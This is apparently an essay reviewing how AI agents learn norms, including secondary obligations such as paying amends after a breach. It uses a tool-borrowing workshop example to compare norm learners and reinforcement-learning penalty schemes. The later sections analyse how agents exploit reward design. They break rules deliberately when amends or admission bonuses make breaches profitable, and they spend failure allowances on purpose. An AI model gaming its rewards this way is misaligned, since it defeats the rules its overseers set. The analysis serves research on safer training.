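But it gains nothing by also learning the payment rule. "Never keep, and if you keep, pay" is logically equivalent to "never keep", so adding the second part makes the formula longer without improving its score. The robot would return the drill whenever it could but, like the robot with the error reading, would have no rule to follow when it was late.

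The main advantage of temporal logic here is that its rules can depend on past events. Kasenberg and colleagues describe a care robot that should help a patient only if the patient's most recent signal gave consent. The robot's current state doesn't record that signal once it has passed. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a demonstrator finds rewarding, to learn this behaviour. The resulting robot did the wrong thing between 30% and 70% of the time in each of the 500 trials.

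A workshop robot would have the same trouble if its state the next morning didn't show that the drill had been out all night. An LTL formula can carry that information forward, but Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their program would take a long time to find one as complicated as the consent rule. They instead tested it on a 4 × 4 grid where the demonstrator followed random rewards rather than norms. In many of the 50 trials, the program produced behaviour that earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator's.

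### Starting from the reproaches

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, describes a different approach by Savarimuthu and colleagues. Their learner detects sanctions, such as one person shouting at another, and examines what the sanctioned person did beforehand. It can recognise disapproval before it has learned any rules. But where people mostly comply, it has few sanctions to learn from.

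A learner that ranks actions by how often a reproach follows them could rank paying as worse than keeping the tool, depending on whether borrowers pay before or after somebody complains. All six reproaches in the workshop came on evenings when a borrower kept a tool, but most borrowers who kept a tool also paid. If all six reproaches fell on paid evenings and came after the payment, then a reproach followed 6 of the 9 payments (67%) but only 6 of the 10 kept tools (60%), and the learner would rank paying as worse. If the reproaches came before the payments, it would correctly rank keeping the tool as worse.

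A learner can also track what happens to a rule after someone breaks it. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, looked for norms in a year of news reports about dealings between governments. They extracted 513,906 sequences of events, each involving two countries, and classified the events into 20 types, such as "consult", "threaten" and "yield". For each possible norm, their program runs a state machine, which tracks whether an obligation is active, fulfilled or violated as events occur. After a violation, the program checks whether the other country expresses disapproval, rejects something or reduces relations.

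The program doesn't check whether the violator makes amends. In the workshop, the state machine for "never keep a tool" would record 10 violations and 6 sanctions. Using Murali and colleagues' formulas, which add a little to each count to avoid zeros, the program would estimate that borrowers comply 89% of the time and that people sanction 58% of violations. Both estimates would be the same if none of the ten borrowers had paid.

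The program can express "if you keep a tool, pay" because its conditional obligations can require a party that has done one thing to do another. A second state machine would count ten times that keeping a tool triggered this rule and one time that a borrower broke it. But the program treats this rule as unrelated to the first norm and doesn't record that its trigger is a violation of that norm.

Of 1,640 candidate norms, Murali and colleagues found 173 that explained the events better than having no norms. The top one was an obligation to consult the other country. Countries complied with it only 22.5% of the time, and only about 1% of violations drew a sanction. Adding this norm improved the model's fit to the real data, but not to any of 58 artificial data sets generated without norms. That is good evidence of a pattern, but with compliance so low, consulting may just be something countries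 often do rather than a duty. Murali and colleagues recognise this difference between normal and normative behaviour, and treat the sanctions as some reason to think these are real norms.

### Testing one rule at a time

Murali and colleagues adapted their method from Cranefield and colleagues, whose program comes closest to learning both of the workshop's rules. The program compares each possible rule with the hypothesis that there are no norms, using likelihood ratios like those calculated earlier from the workshop's reproaches and payments. It assumes that people usually choose at random among the plans that comply with the rule, and otherwise among all plans. Its possible rules include "never do n" and "after c, eventually do n", so it can express both "never keep" and "if you keep, pay".

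With the same three plans as before, an assumed compliance rate of 99%, and no reproaches, the 100 evenings multiply the odds of each rule as follows:

| Rule | Change in odds against "no norms" |
|---|---|
| Never keep | × 10²²·⁷ |
| If you keep, pay | × 10¹⁵·³ |
| Never pay | × 0.008 |

The program ranks the primary obligation first and also accepts the payment rule, whereas the counting method forbids paying. A robot that followed both rules would try to return the drill every evening and pay when it failed, as it should under the secondary-obligation reading.

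Oddly, though, all the evidence in favour of the payment rule comes from the 90 evenings when the borrower returned the tool, and so complied with "if you keep, pay" by not keeping anything. The ten late evenings reduce the rule's odds by a factor of about 2.7, because one payment is missing and the program's assumed compliance rate is 99%. The payments that were made do help to rule out "never pay".

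This becomes a problem if the program considers the two rules together, an extension that Cranefield and colleagues leave for future work. Returning the tool is the only plan that complies with "never keep", and the only one that complies with both rules. Anyone who doesn't comply chooses at random among all three plans. The pair of rules predicts the same behaviour as "never keep" alone, so the payments aren't evidence for adding the second rule.

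The program goes wrong by assuming that a person either follows every rule or ignores them all, when someone who makes amends has broken one rule and is following another. If the program let borrowers decide separately whether to comply with each rule, the ten late evenings would favour adding the payment rule by about five to one.

Cranefield and colleagues tested their program on a random network of 35 points, where rules governed which points people had to visit or avoid. They compared it with the learners of Savarimuthu and colleagues and of Oren and Meneguzzi. Precision is the share of the plans chosen by the learner that really complied with the norms, and recall is the share of all compliant plans that the learner was willing to use. After 20 observations, the averages were:

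| Learner | Precision and recall, 1% violations | Precision and recall, 30% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Cranefield and colleagues | 65% and 96% | 67% and 85% |
| Savarimuthu and colleagues | 45% and 5% | 5% and 1% |
| Oren and Meneguzzi | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

The older learners inferred so many rules that they treated nearly every plan as forbidden. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to them, because Cranefield and colleagues wrote the test norms in their own program's format and set Oren and Meneguzzi's threshold at only 0.5. With that threshold, a step that people took on 60% of evenings could count as forbidden. Even with these advantages, the new program's precision was only about two-thirds, so around a third of the plans it chose broke a norm.

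### A rule that applies only after the breach

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner evaluates the payment rule more sensibly. It represents an obligation as a trigger, a goal, and a time limit. "If you keep a tool, pay" fits this format as long as the world state includes whether a tool is out after closing time. The trigger could be "your tool is late", the goal "you have paid", and the time limit the next morning.

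None of the 68 norms in their experiments is triggered by an agent's own violation of another norm. Some require an agent to pay someone after a certain number of steps without paying, and one requires agents to sanction others who violate norms.

The program assumes that people normally pursue their own rewards while respecting prohibitions, and that they ignore an obligation until something triggers it. They then concentrate on fulfilling it. A borrower who knows only "if you keep, pay" therefore doesn't consider the £5 when deciding whether to keep the tool. As a result, the program evaluates the payment rule using only the ten late evenings, not the 90 when the tool was returned.

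If we treat each decision as a single choice, ignore what the drill and the money are worth, and use Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's settings, people comply with a norm about 73% of the time and choose evenly if there is no norm. Each norm starts with a probability of 5%, and the robot acts on it once this reaches 95%. The ban on keeping tools easily passes 95%, but the payment rule rises only to about 46%. At the same rate of payment, the program would need about 210 evenings to accept the payment rule.

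In the meantime, a robot that had learned the ban but not the payment rule would be in the same position as one that had learned the error reading. A robot that had learned the payment rule but not the ban would behave more strangely. It would ignore the £5 until it was already late, so it would keep the drill for a benefit of £1 and then pay £5. A robot with the price reading, by contrast, would keep the drill only when having it was worth more than £5.

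With two modes, it also matters how the programmer writes the primary obligation. If borrowing a drill triggers a duty to return it by closing time, the robot switches modes as soon as it picks up the drill, then heads for the rack without drilling anything. Forbidding the robot to have the drill after closing time avoids this.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's program also evaluates each norm as if it were the only one. This avoids evaluating every combination of 68 norms, but it can't account for one norm already explaining the evidence for another. In the workshop, the program could accept "never keep a tool", "never keep a tool on a quiet evening" and "never keep a power tool" all at once. When the community in their experiments practised five norms, the program had found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. When the community practised one norm, only 6% of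 the accepted norms were real.

One of the five norms required "farmers" to pay "cleaners". The farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the program tended to infer that there was no such norm. After 300 steps, its average confidence in the norm was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that learners need to distinguish an unintentional failure to comply from the absence of a norm.

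Obligations were also harder to pass on than prohibitions. When new agents replaced old ones, a ban on eating apples from sparse orchards survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations could die out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because agents had fewer chances to see others fulfil them. A secondary obligation should be even harder to pass on, because newcomers can see it fulfilled only after somebody breaks another rule.

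### Treating the borrowers as experts

Some methods assume that the people they watch are following the rules. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, use a particularly simple method:

1. The first action the program sees in a situation becomes obligatory there.
2. If it later sees a different action in the same situation, both become permitted.
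3. Any action it has never seen in that situation is forbidden.

In the workshop, the program observes borrowers returning tools at closing time and infers that returning them is obligatory. After one borrower keeps a tool, it classes both returning and keeping as permitted, and it never reverses this, however many tools people return afterwards. For the period after closing time, it first learns that late borrowers must pay, but after the one evening when a borrower doesn't pay, it classes not paying as permitted too, so the robot may keep the drill and pay nothing.

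Without that unpaid evening, the program would have learned the price reading, in which a borrower may either return the tool or keep it, but must pay if they keep it. It would have learned this even if all the borrowers had felt guilty, because it has no way to record that an expert did something wrong.

The method works well when the assumption is true. Scheutz and Little tested it in a simulated supermarket with 437 locations. From 1,000 demonstrations of walking to the shopping baskets, it found a single obligatory action in 278 of the 349 locations that mattered. A program that then practised the task within these limits succeeded almost every time from the start, while one without them took around 1,500 attempts to become reliable. On a full shopping trip, an unrestricted program could commit more than 50 violations per attempt early in its training.

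A second part of their method looks for places that different demonstrations have in common and infers obligations from what changes between them. It learned that shoppers must eventually have a basket and eventually pay. If the workshop's traces continued into the next day and every tool came back, the method could learn that borrowers must eventually return tools. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a borrower who brought the drill back a week later would have complied.

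*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a program that starts with a list of norms and learns the weight of each. It looks for weights that make the observed behaviour close to the best way of satisfying the norms. This could suit the workshop, since someone might give the program both "never keep" and "if you keep, pay" and use it to infer which has more weight.

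First, though, the program simplifies the behaviour. It counts an action as permissible in a situation if a person performs it there even once, and it treats all permissible actions as equally likely. The 90 returned tools and 10 kept ones become an even split. If the list contained "never keep" and "always keep", the program would best match that split by giving them equal weight. It would do the same if borrowers had kept one tool in a thousand evenings. Separating urgent evenings from quiet ones doesn't help, because borrowers returned some tools and kept others on both kinds of evening.

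The program loses the evidence from the payments in the same way. It treats nine payments and one non-payment as an even split, so it learns nothing about whether late borrowers should pay. It can tolerate conflicting norms, but it assumes that the demonstrator always handles the conflict as well as possible.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the program on a 3 × 3 grid, where an agent wanted to stay in one square and avoid another. In three of four tests, the learned weights reproduced the agent's behaviour exactly, though the weights themselves were less accurate. In one of these three, the program recovered weights of 0.67 and 0.33 when the true weights were 0.5 and 0.5. In the fourth test, the program got some of the behaviour wrong. Its running time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which they say makes it impractical for real systems.

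### Newer learners

Language models can avoid some of these format problems because they can write a rule such as "tools must be back by closing time, and anyone who keeps one should pay £5 to make up for it" in ordinary English. Recent benchmarks don't test whether a model would infer that rule from behaviour.

In NormGym's simulated communities, a norm sorts behaviour into permissible and impermissible. Li and colleagues allow the sorting to depend on an agent's own history, so a norm could forbid a late borrower from leaving without paying. But each community has only one hidden norm, and two categories can't express that returning the tool is best, keeping it and paying is worse, and keeping it without paying is worst.

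Wynn and colleagues also asked each newcomer in the exam-question debates to state what it thought each group member believed the norm was, and to rate how strongly that member was teaching and enforcing it. The form has no rating for making amends. A newcomer could mention an apology when describing the norm, but nothing prompts it to look for one.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a review of norm-learning methods, discusses the problems of detecting prohibitions that nobody enforces and adapting to changing norms without starting again. It also describes learners that check a possible norm by asking other agents. This approach would suit the workshop, where a learner could find out more from a single question than from another 100 evenings of payments.

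No published program seems to learn secondary obligations from behaviour and link them to the breaches they follow. The nearest work, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, checks such obligations in a trained agent. It forces the agent to break its primary obligation, then verifies whether the secondary one holds from that point on. Someone could test a workshop robot similarly by placing it across the room from the rack after closing time, with the drill in its hand. If it paid, it would have learned what to do once it was late. It might still be late on purpose, so a second test would have to start before closing time, when the robot could still return the drill.

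## How does an agent learn to break a rule and then repair, and what prevents it?

A robot that always pays when it is late may still be late on purpose. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and learns to favour whatever earns the highest total. The robot will learn to keep the drill and pay £5 if doing so earns the most reward.

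### The arithmetic of two penalties

Suppose again that having the drill overnight is worth £8 to the robot. Its trainers add two penalties, also measured in pounds: c for any breach, and a further e for a breach that the robot doesn't repair. The robot has three options:

- Return the drill: 0.
- Keep it and pay: 8 − 5 − c, or 3 − c.
- Keep it and don't pay: 8 − c − e.

Once the robot has kept the drill, it loses c whatever it does next, so it pays if e is more than 5. If it would pay, it returns the drill only if 3 − c is below zero, that is, if c is more than 3.

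When e is 6 and c is 2, keeping the drill and paying earns £1, and the other two options earn nothing, so the robot breaks the rule and repairs the breach every time. If c is 4 instead, keeping the drill and paying loses £1, so the robot returns the drill. If its battery dies across the room from the rack, it still pays, because paying costs £5 and not paying costs £6.

Trainers can't make the first robot more punctual by raising e, the penalty for not paying, to 100, because a robot that pays never incurs it. The penalty c also has to be high enough to deter lateness even on the evenings when keeping the drill is worth most. If an urgent job makes the drill worth £12, the robot with c = 4 keeps it and comes out £3 ahead.

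The trainers might reward repair with a bonus, b, instead of penalising its absence. Keeping the drill and paying then earns 3 − c + b, and keeping it without paying earns 8 − c. The robot will still pay only if b is more than 5.

| Breach penalty (c) | Incentive to repair | Keep and pay | Keep, don't pay | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Penalty of 6 | 1 | 0 | Keeps and pays |
| 4 | Penalty of 6 | −1 | −2 | Returns |
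| 6 | Bonus of 6 | 3 | 2 | Keeps and pays |
| 6 | Bonus of 12 | 9 | 2 | Keeps and pays |
| 10 | Bonus of 6 | −1 | −2 | Returns |

In the third row the bonus cancels the breach penalty, so the robot gains £3 by keeping the drill, exactly as if the £5 were a rental charge. The trainers have turned the amends into a price, much as the Haifa day-care centres did without offering a bonus. In the fourth row the bonus is more than c + 5, and the robot gains £1 by keeping a drill it has no use for, so it would take drills home just to pay the £5 and collect the bonus.

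The last row has the same payoffs as the second, because a repair bonus of b with a breach penalty of c is equivalent to a breach penalty of c − b with a further penalty of b for not repairing. Bonuses can therefore work, but they are easy to get wrong, because raising the bonus to encourage repair also lowers the total penalty for breaching and then repairing.

The timing of the penalty also matters, because reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. If each step of delay reduces a penalty's weight by 10%, a £6 penalty that arrives two steps after the robot could have paid £5 counts as only £4.86. The robot therefore keeps its £5 and accepts the penalty.

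### When every breach costs the same

Trainers could avoid choosing c by putting the rules ahead of the robot's own task. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a method that can do this, norm-guided reinforcement learning. During training, a theorem prover checks each action against a written list of norms, and the agent receives a fixed penalty for any action the norms forbid. The agent estimates future penalties and future task rewards separately. In one version, it first picks the actions with the best penalty estimate, then chooses among them by estimated task reward. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best.

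The method reduced ordinary breaches in a miniature version of the video game Pac-Man where a norm forbade eating the ghost. Agents trained without the norm ate 0.85 ghosts per game on average, while those trained with it ate 0.14.

Neufeld recognised that this approach could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. An agent can take only one action at a time, so a duty to do one thing forbids every other action. The second-best action therefore incurs the same penalty as the worst one, which means that e, in the workshop's terms, is zero.

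In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) demonstrated the failure in a game called Travelling Merchant. The merchant earns rewards for collecting wood and ore and selling them at a market across the map. Bandits attack in certain areas, where the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape. The "pacifist" norms forbid the merchant from entering these dangerous areas, but if it is attacked in one, they require it to negotiate by handing over its goods. The merchant can't avoid the first dangerous area on the map, but it can go around the second.

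The norm-guided merchant went around the second area. In the first, it fought, because fighting and negotiating incurred the same penalty and fighting let it keep its goods.

Neufeld's remedy was to count violations. Fighting breaks two norms and negotiating breaks one. The new agent chooses in three stages:

1. It finds the actions that minimise the expected number of future steps with any violation, giving earlier steps more weight.
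2. Among those, it finds the actions that break the fewest norms now.
3. Among those, it takes the one that is best for its task.

This merchant handed over its goods in the first area and avoided the second. In the workshop, returning the drill would count as no violations, keeping it and paying as one, and keeping it without paying as two. A robot trained this way would return the drill even if an urgent job made keeping it worth £1,000. Neufeld calls this inflexibility a limitation, since an agent's task may sometimes be important enough to justify a breach. The method also can't represent duties that extend over time, such as returning something by a deadline.

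An agent that puts norms first may still breach one deliberately. In another test, the map had four dangerous areas, and a merchant who went around the second would later be forced through two more. The agent chose to enter the second area, which reduced its total number of breaches, and handed over its goods whenever it was attacked. The workshop robot might similarly keep a drill tonight if that would prevent it from being late twice next week. An observer would see the robot deliberately break a rule and then make amends, although the robot isn't treating the payment as a price.

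### Restraining bolts

Another method, called a restraining bolt, expresses each norm as a formula in temporal logic with its own reward, which the agent receives whenever its behaviour satisfies the formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that this works badly for conditional norms, because an agent satisfies "if you are at a tree, don't cut it" whenever it isn't at a tree.

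In a worked example on a small map, the merchant earns a reward of r for every step that complies with a ban on cutting wood. Obeying the ban is worthwhile only if r is more than 103. But if r is more than 60, the merchant does better by staying in a dangerous area and collecting the reward until its time runs out. So no value of r makes the merchant both obey the ban and get to the market. A workshop robot rewarded for every hour without an overdue drill might likewise put off its jobs.

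Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method. Their normative restraining bolt penalises violations, with a separate formula and penalty for each norm. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) uses a driving example to explain how this suits contrary-to-duty rules. A car must stay 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind, and if the one behind comes too close, the car should slow down to leave more space in front. A tailgated car breaks the first rule whatever it does, but it can still avoid the second penalty by slowing down.

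For the pacifist merchant, Neufeld and colleagues chose penalties of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods when attacked. These correspond to c and e in the workshop. The second penalty is much larger because the merchant loses far more than 5 by handing over a load of wood and ore. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant negotiated in the first area and avoided the second.

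The merchant avoided the second area only because the bolt resets after each violation. A formula such as "at some point, the merchant was in danger" stays true once it becomes true. Without a reset, the bolt would keep penalising the merchant wherever it went, so the merchant would have no reason to avoid another breach. Similarly, a robot penalised indefinitely for returning its first drill late would have no reason to return any drill after that.

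Neufeld and colleagues handle exceptions with a reward that cancels a penalty. In one test, the merchant loses 100 for cutting wood but gains 100 if it was carrying none at the time. It learned to cut wood once and then stop. This works for a real exception, because a permitted act shouldn't carry a net penalty. But the bonus that cancels c uses the same arithmetic. A programmer who entered "a borrower may keep the drill if she pays £5" as a permission would turn amends into a price, and nothing in the bolt would reveal the mistake.

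### Calculating the penalties

The penalties of 5 and 120 came from trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan calculate penalties instead in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. The trainer ranks the norms by importance. An algorithm then finds every policy that is best under some combination of penalties, and calculates the smallest penalties that make the policy matching the trainer's ranking beat all the others.

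For the pacifist norms, the calculated penalties were 2.9 and 67.7, so the earlier penalties had been about 1.7 and 1.8 times as large as necessary. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under the calculated penalties minimises expected violations of the most important norm, then, among the policies that achieve this, minimises expected violations of the next most important, and so on. As before, earlier violations count for more than later ones.

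The proof applies only to the environment the trainer described. In a workshop where the drill is always worth £8, the smallest sufficient penalties are just over £3 for the breach and just over £5 for not paying. If a £12 job came along that the trainer hadn't included, the robot would keep the drill. The calculation also took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory for another pair of norms on the merchant's small map, and the number of policies to compare can grow exponentially with the number of situations.

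In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) moved to a larger Pac-Man maze, where this calculation would be infeasible, and trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN. In the most relevant test, the norm with priority required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points. A second norm forbade eating ghosts, and a third required Pac-Man to give up a turn after eating one. A good agent would therefore break the ban once per game and then give up a turn.

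| Average violations per game | PPO, no norms | PPO, with norms | DQN, no norms | DQN, with norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to eat a ghost in time | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Ate a ghost | 3.64 | 1.10 | 3.71 | 0.86 |
| Didn't give up a turn afterwards | 3.39 | 0.003 | 3.43 | 0 |

Both agents almost always made the required repair. PPO agents trained with the lost-turn rule ate slightly more ghosts per game than those trained without it (1.10 compared with 1.03), which may hint that having a repair available encourages breaches. However, Neufeld and colleagues looked for new penalties for each set of norms, so the extra rule may not have caused the increase. The DQN results are harder to compare because that agent played badly without the lost-turn rule, winning only 18% of its games.

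Neufeld and colleagues gave up strict priorities because an agent that has one will avoid even a small risk of violating it. If a self-driving car's first priority is to avoid collisions, it will never leave the garage, since every journey carries some risk of one. A robot with a strict priority on returning drills might likewise never borrow one, since its battery could always die. The researchers instead score policies so that a large improvement on a less important norm can outweigh a slight deterioration on a more important one. For each set of norms, they try 100 combinations of penalties and keep the best of them. This is practical in a larger environment, but the 100 might not include the best possible combination.

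Delayed penalties were a problem here too. Agents that learned from images of the maze failed when the norms conflicted, because the penalty for not eating a ghost came too long after the choices that led to it. A robot whose £5 payment is due the next morning might have the same difficulty.

### Checking a robot after training

The workshop robots with c = 2 and c = 4 would both pass the forced-breach check from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, because both pay once they are late. The check confirms that e is large enough but doesn't test c.

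Using the same logic to check the primary obligation would imply, strangely, that the robot with c = 2 ought to keep the drill. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* defines an agent's obligations as whatever all of its optimal strategies guarantee, with "optimal" meaning the highest expected reward, and this robot's only optimal strategy is to keep the drill and pay. The logic is useful for finding out what a reward commits an agent to, but the designer has to compare the result with a separate list of what the agent should do.

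The same work includes an algorithm that modifies an agent's policy to satisfy an obligation of this kind. In its example, a drone carrying biohazardous material to a hospital ought to avoid a playground with high probability. The obligation has to allow for failures because the drone's movements succeed only 70% of the time.

That allowance could be a problem in the workshop. Suppose the designer requires the robot to return the drill on at least 95% of evenings, expecting a few flat batteries. If the robot still earns £1 after breaking the rule and paying, then maximising its reward within this limit means using up any remaining allowance by being late on purpose. The designer could avoid this by making c large enough that deliberate lateness isn't profitable, or by counting deliberate breaches separately from accidents.

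### Copying people who break the rule and pay

A robot can also learn the whole sequence without rewards, by imitating the people in the log. Neufeld objects to learning ethics from human demonstrations partly because nobody has proposed a way to verify that the demonstrations are ethical. The workshop log contains ten late evenings, and a program that reproduces the frequencies in its data will keep the drill on 10% of evenings and pay on 90% of those.

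The problem gets worse if the trainers add more examples of repair, because those examples also teach the robot to commit more breaches. Since the log has only nine payments, they might add another 90 evenings on which a borrower kept a tool and paid. The log would then have 190 evenings, 100 of them late. The robot would pay on 99% of its late evenings, but it would also keep the drill on 53% of all evenings.

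They can prevent this by not training the robot to produce the breach. A language model, for example, learns by predicting each piece of a text from what came before. Its trainers can leave a mistaken step in the text as context without training the model to produce that step. If they do this for keeping the drill, the robot learns what to do at closing time only from the 90 evenings when people returned the tool, and what to do afterwards from the 100 late ones. It then returns the drill every evening and, if something goes wrong, pays 99% of the time.

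Hiding one step may not be enough when people say what they plan to do. Suppose a borrower writes at noon, "I'll hang on to the drill tonight and leave a fiver." If the trainers hide the act but not the message, the robot still learns to plan a breach. They would have to hide every step that leads to the breach, which requires knowing that the borrower was in the wrong. If an exception allowed her to keep the drill, hiding those steps would teach the robot to return a drill it was entitled to keep.

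This reasoning assumes that the robot matches frequencies exactly in each situation. A large language model may generalise differently. For instance, it might learn to recognise careless borrowers and act like one only when its instructions resemble what a careless borrower would write.

What works for slips in arithmetic may not work for broken rules. Someone who writes 7 × 8 = 54 and then corrects it to 56 has the right answer and gained nothing from the slip. The borrower who pays £5 hasn't undone the breach, and she had the use of the drill. If later training rewards only correct final answers, a model has little reason to make slips on purpose. But if it rewards a borrower for ending the evening with her debts settled, keeping the drill and paying earns the same reward as returning it, and she also gets £8 of use from the drill.

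Many AI systems learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement. A robot that copied the log would keep the drill and pay on one evening in ten. Reinforcement would then strengthen this habit if c = 2, because the robot would already have discovered that it increases its reward, but should remove it if c = 4.

### Rewarding admissions

If trainers can't see every breach, they may want the robot to report its own. But a bonus for each admission, like a bonus for each repair, can make breaking the rule profitable. With c = 4, keeping the drill and paying loses £1. An extra £2 for admitting the breach turns this into a gain of £1, so the robot breaks the rule, pays and confesses.

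The trainers can avoid this by rewarding an accurate report every evening, including "I returned the drill on time". A truthful robot then gets the same reward for its report whether or not it broke the rule, so the reward doesn't encourage it to break the rule.

But the robot also has to prefer telling the truth to lying. Suppose the trainers discover half of the breaches that it denies. They give it a penalty of c = 4 for any breach they know about, including those it admits, and a reward of a for any report they believe. Admitting a breach earns the robot a − 4. Denying it earns a if the trainers don't discover the breach and −4 if they do, or a/2 − 2 on average. The robot admits the breach only if a is more than 4. If the trainers discover only a fifth of the breaches it denies, a has to be more than 16.

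The trainers could instead promise not to penalise anything on the basis of an admission. The robot then always does better by telling the truth. But the breach penalty now applies only when the trainers find out some other way, so its expected cost falls from £4 to £2. That is less than the £3 that the robot gains by keeping the drill and paying, so it starts breaking the rule again and reports each breach. To prevent this, the trainers would need to raise c above 6.

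A reward for honesty therefore doesn't have to increase violations, but an amnesty can. An experiment that rewards a model for admitting violations should report how often the model breaks the rules as well as how often it admits doing so.

### Comparing the safeguards

Three of the safeguards lead to different behaviour when circumstances change:

| Safeguard | Drill worth £8 | Drill worth £12 | Already late by accident |
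|---|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties, c = 4 and e = 6 | Returns | Keeps and pays | Pays |
| Imitation, with repair learned only from late evenings | Returns | Returns | Pays 99% of the time |
| Strict order: avoid breaches, then repair, then do the job | Returns | Returns | Pays |

Separate penalties are the easiest to add to an existing system, but they require knowing how tempting a breach can be and detecting breaches. Imitation requires neither, because the robot isn't weighing penalties, but it offers no protection if later training rewards the robot for something else. A strict order, like the one expressed by r ⊗ p, works best against temptation, though the robot may refuse to borrow anything. The softer order that Neufeld and colleagues used for Pac-Man would let it borrow, but would also allow some breaches.

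All three are easier to maintain with a record that keeps the breach separate from the repair. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) defines such a record for simulated societies. Each violation has its own time stamp and stays on the record after the agent repairs it. A repair counts only if it comes after the violation, and each violation needs a separate repair. With this record, the robot couldn't pay £5 at noon to cover the coming evening, or settle two late nights with one payment.

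Keeping a record of violations doesn't deter anyone by itself. In Mellema and Dignum's main example, someone who drops litter in a plaza must pick it up, and pays a fine only if they don't do so in time. This amounts to setting c to zero. An agent trained with these sanctions would drop its litter whenever picking it up later was easier than finding a bin, even though the record would list every violation.

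None of these safeguards helps if the robot misinterprets the £5. If it is a fee, all three robots return drills they could have rented. The robot could ask the members, and the same arithmetic shows when that is worthwhile. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the £5 is amends and a 30% chance that it is a fee, and that c = 4 applies only if it is amends. Keeping the drill and paying is then worth 3 − 0.7 × 4, or 20p on average, so the robot keeps the drill even though it thinks doing so is probably wrong.

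If the robot asked first, it would keep the drill only if the £5 was a fee, and would gain 0.3 × £3, or 90p on average. The answer is therefore worth 70p an evening, or £21 over 30 evenings. But the trainers have to apply the penalty whether or not the robot has asked. If they excuse breaches committed in ignorance, the robot earns £3 an evening by not asking, which gives it a reason not to ask.

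If the members say that the £5 is a fee, the trainers don't have to start again. The ordered restraining bolt keeps a separate estimate for each norm, so the trainers can switch off the duty to return the drill by setting its penalty to zero. They may have to recalculate the other penalties, but they don't have to repeat the most demanding part of the computation. While the robot waits for an answer, it can return the drill every evening, which costs it at most £3 a night and ensures that nobody finds the drill missing.
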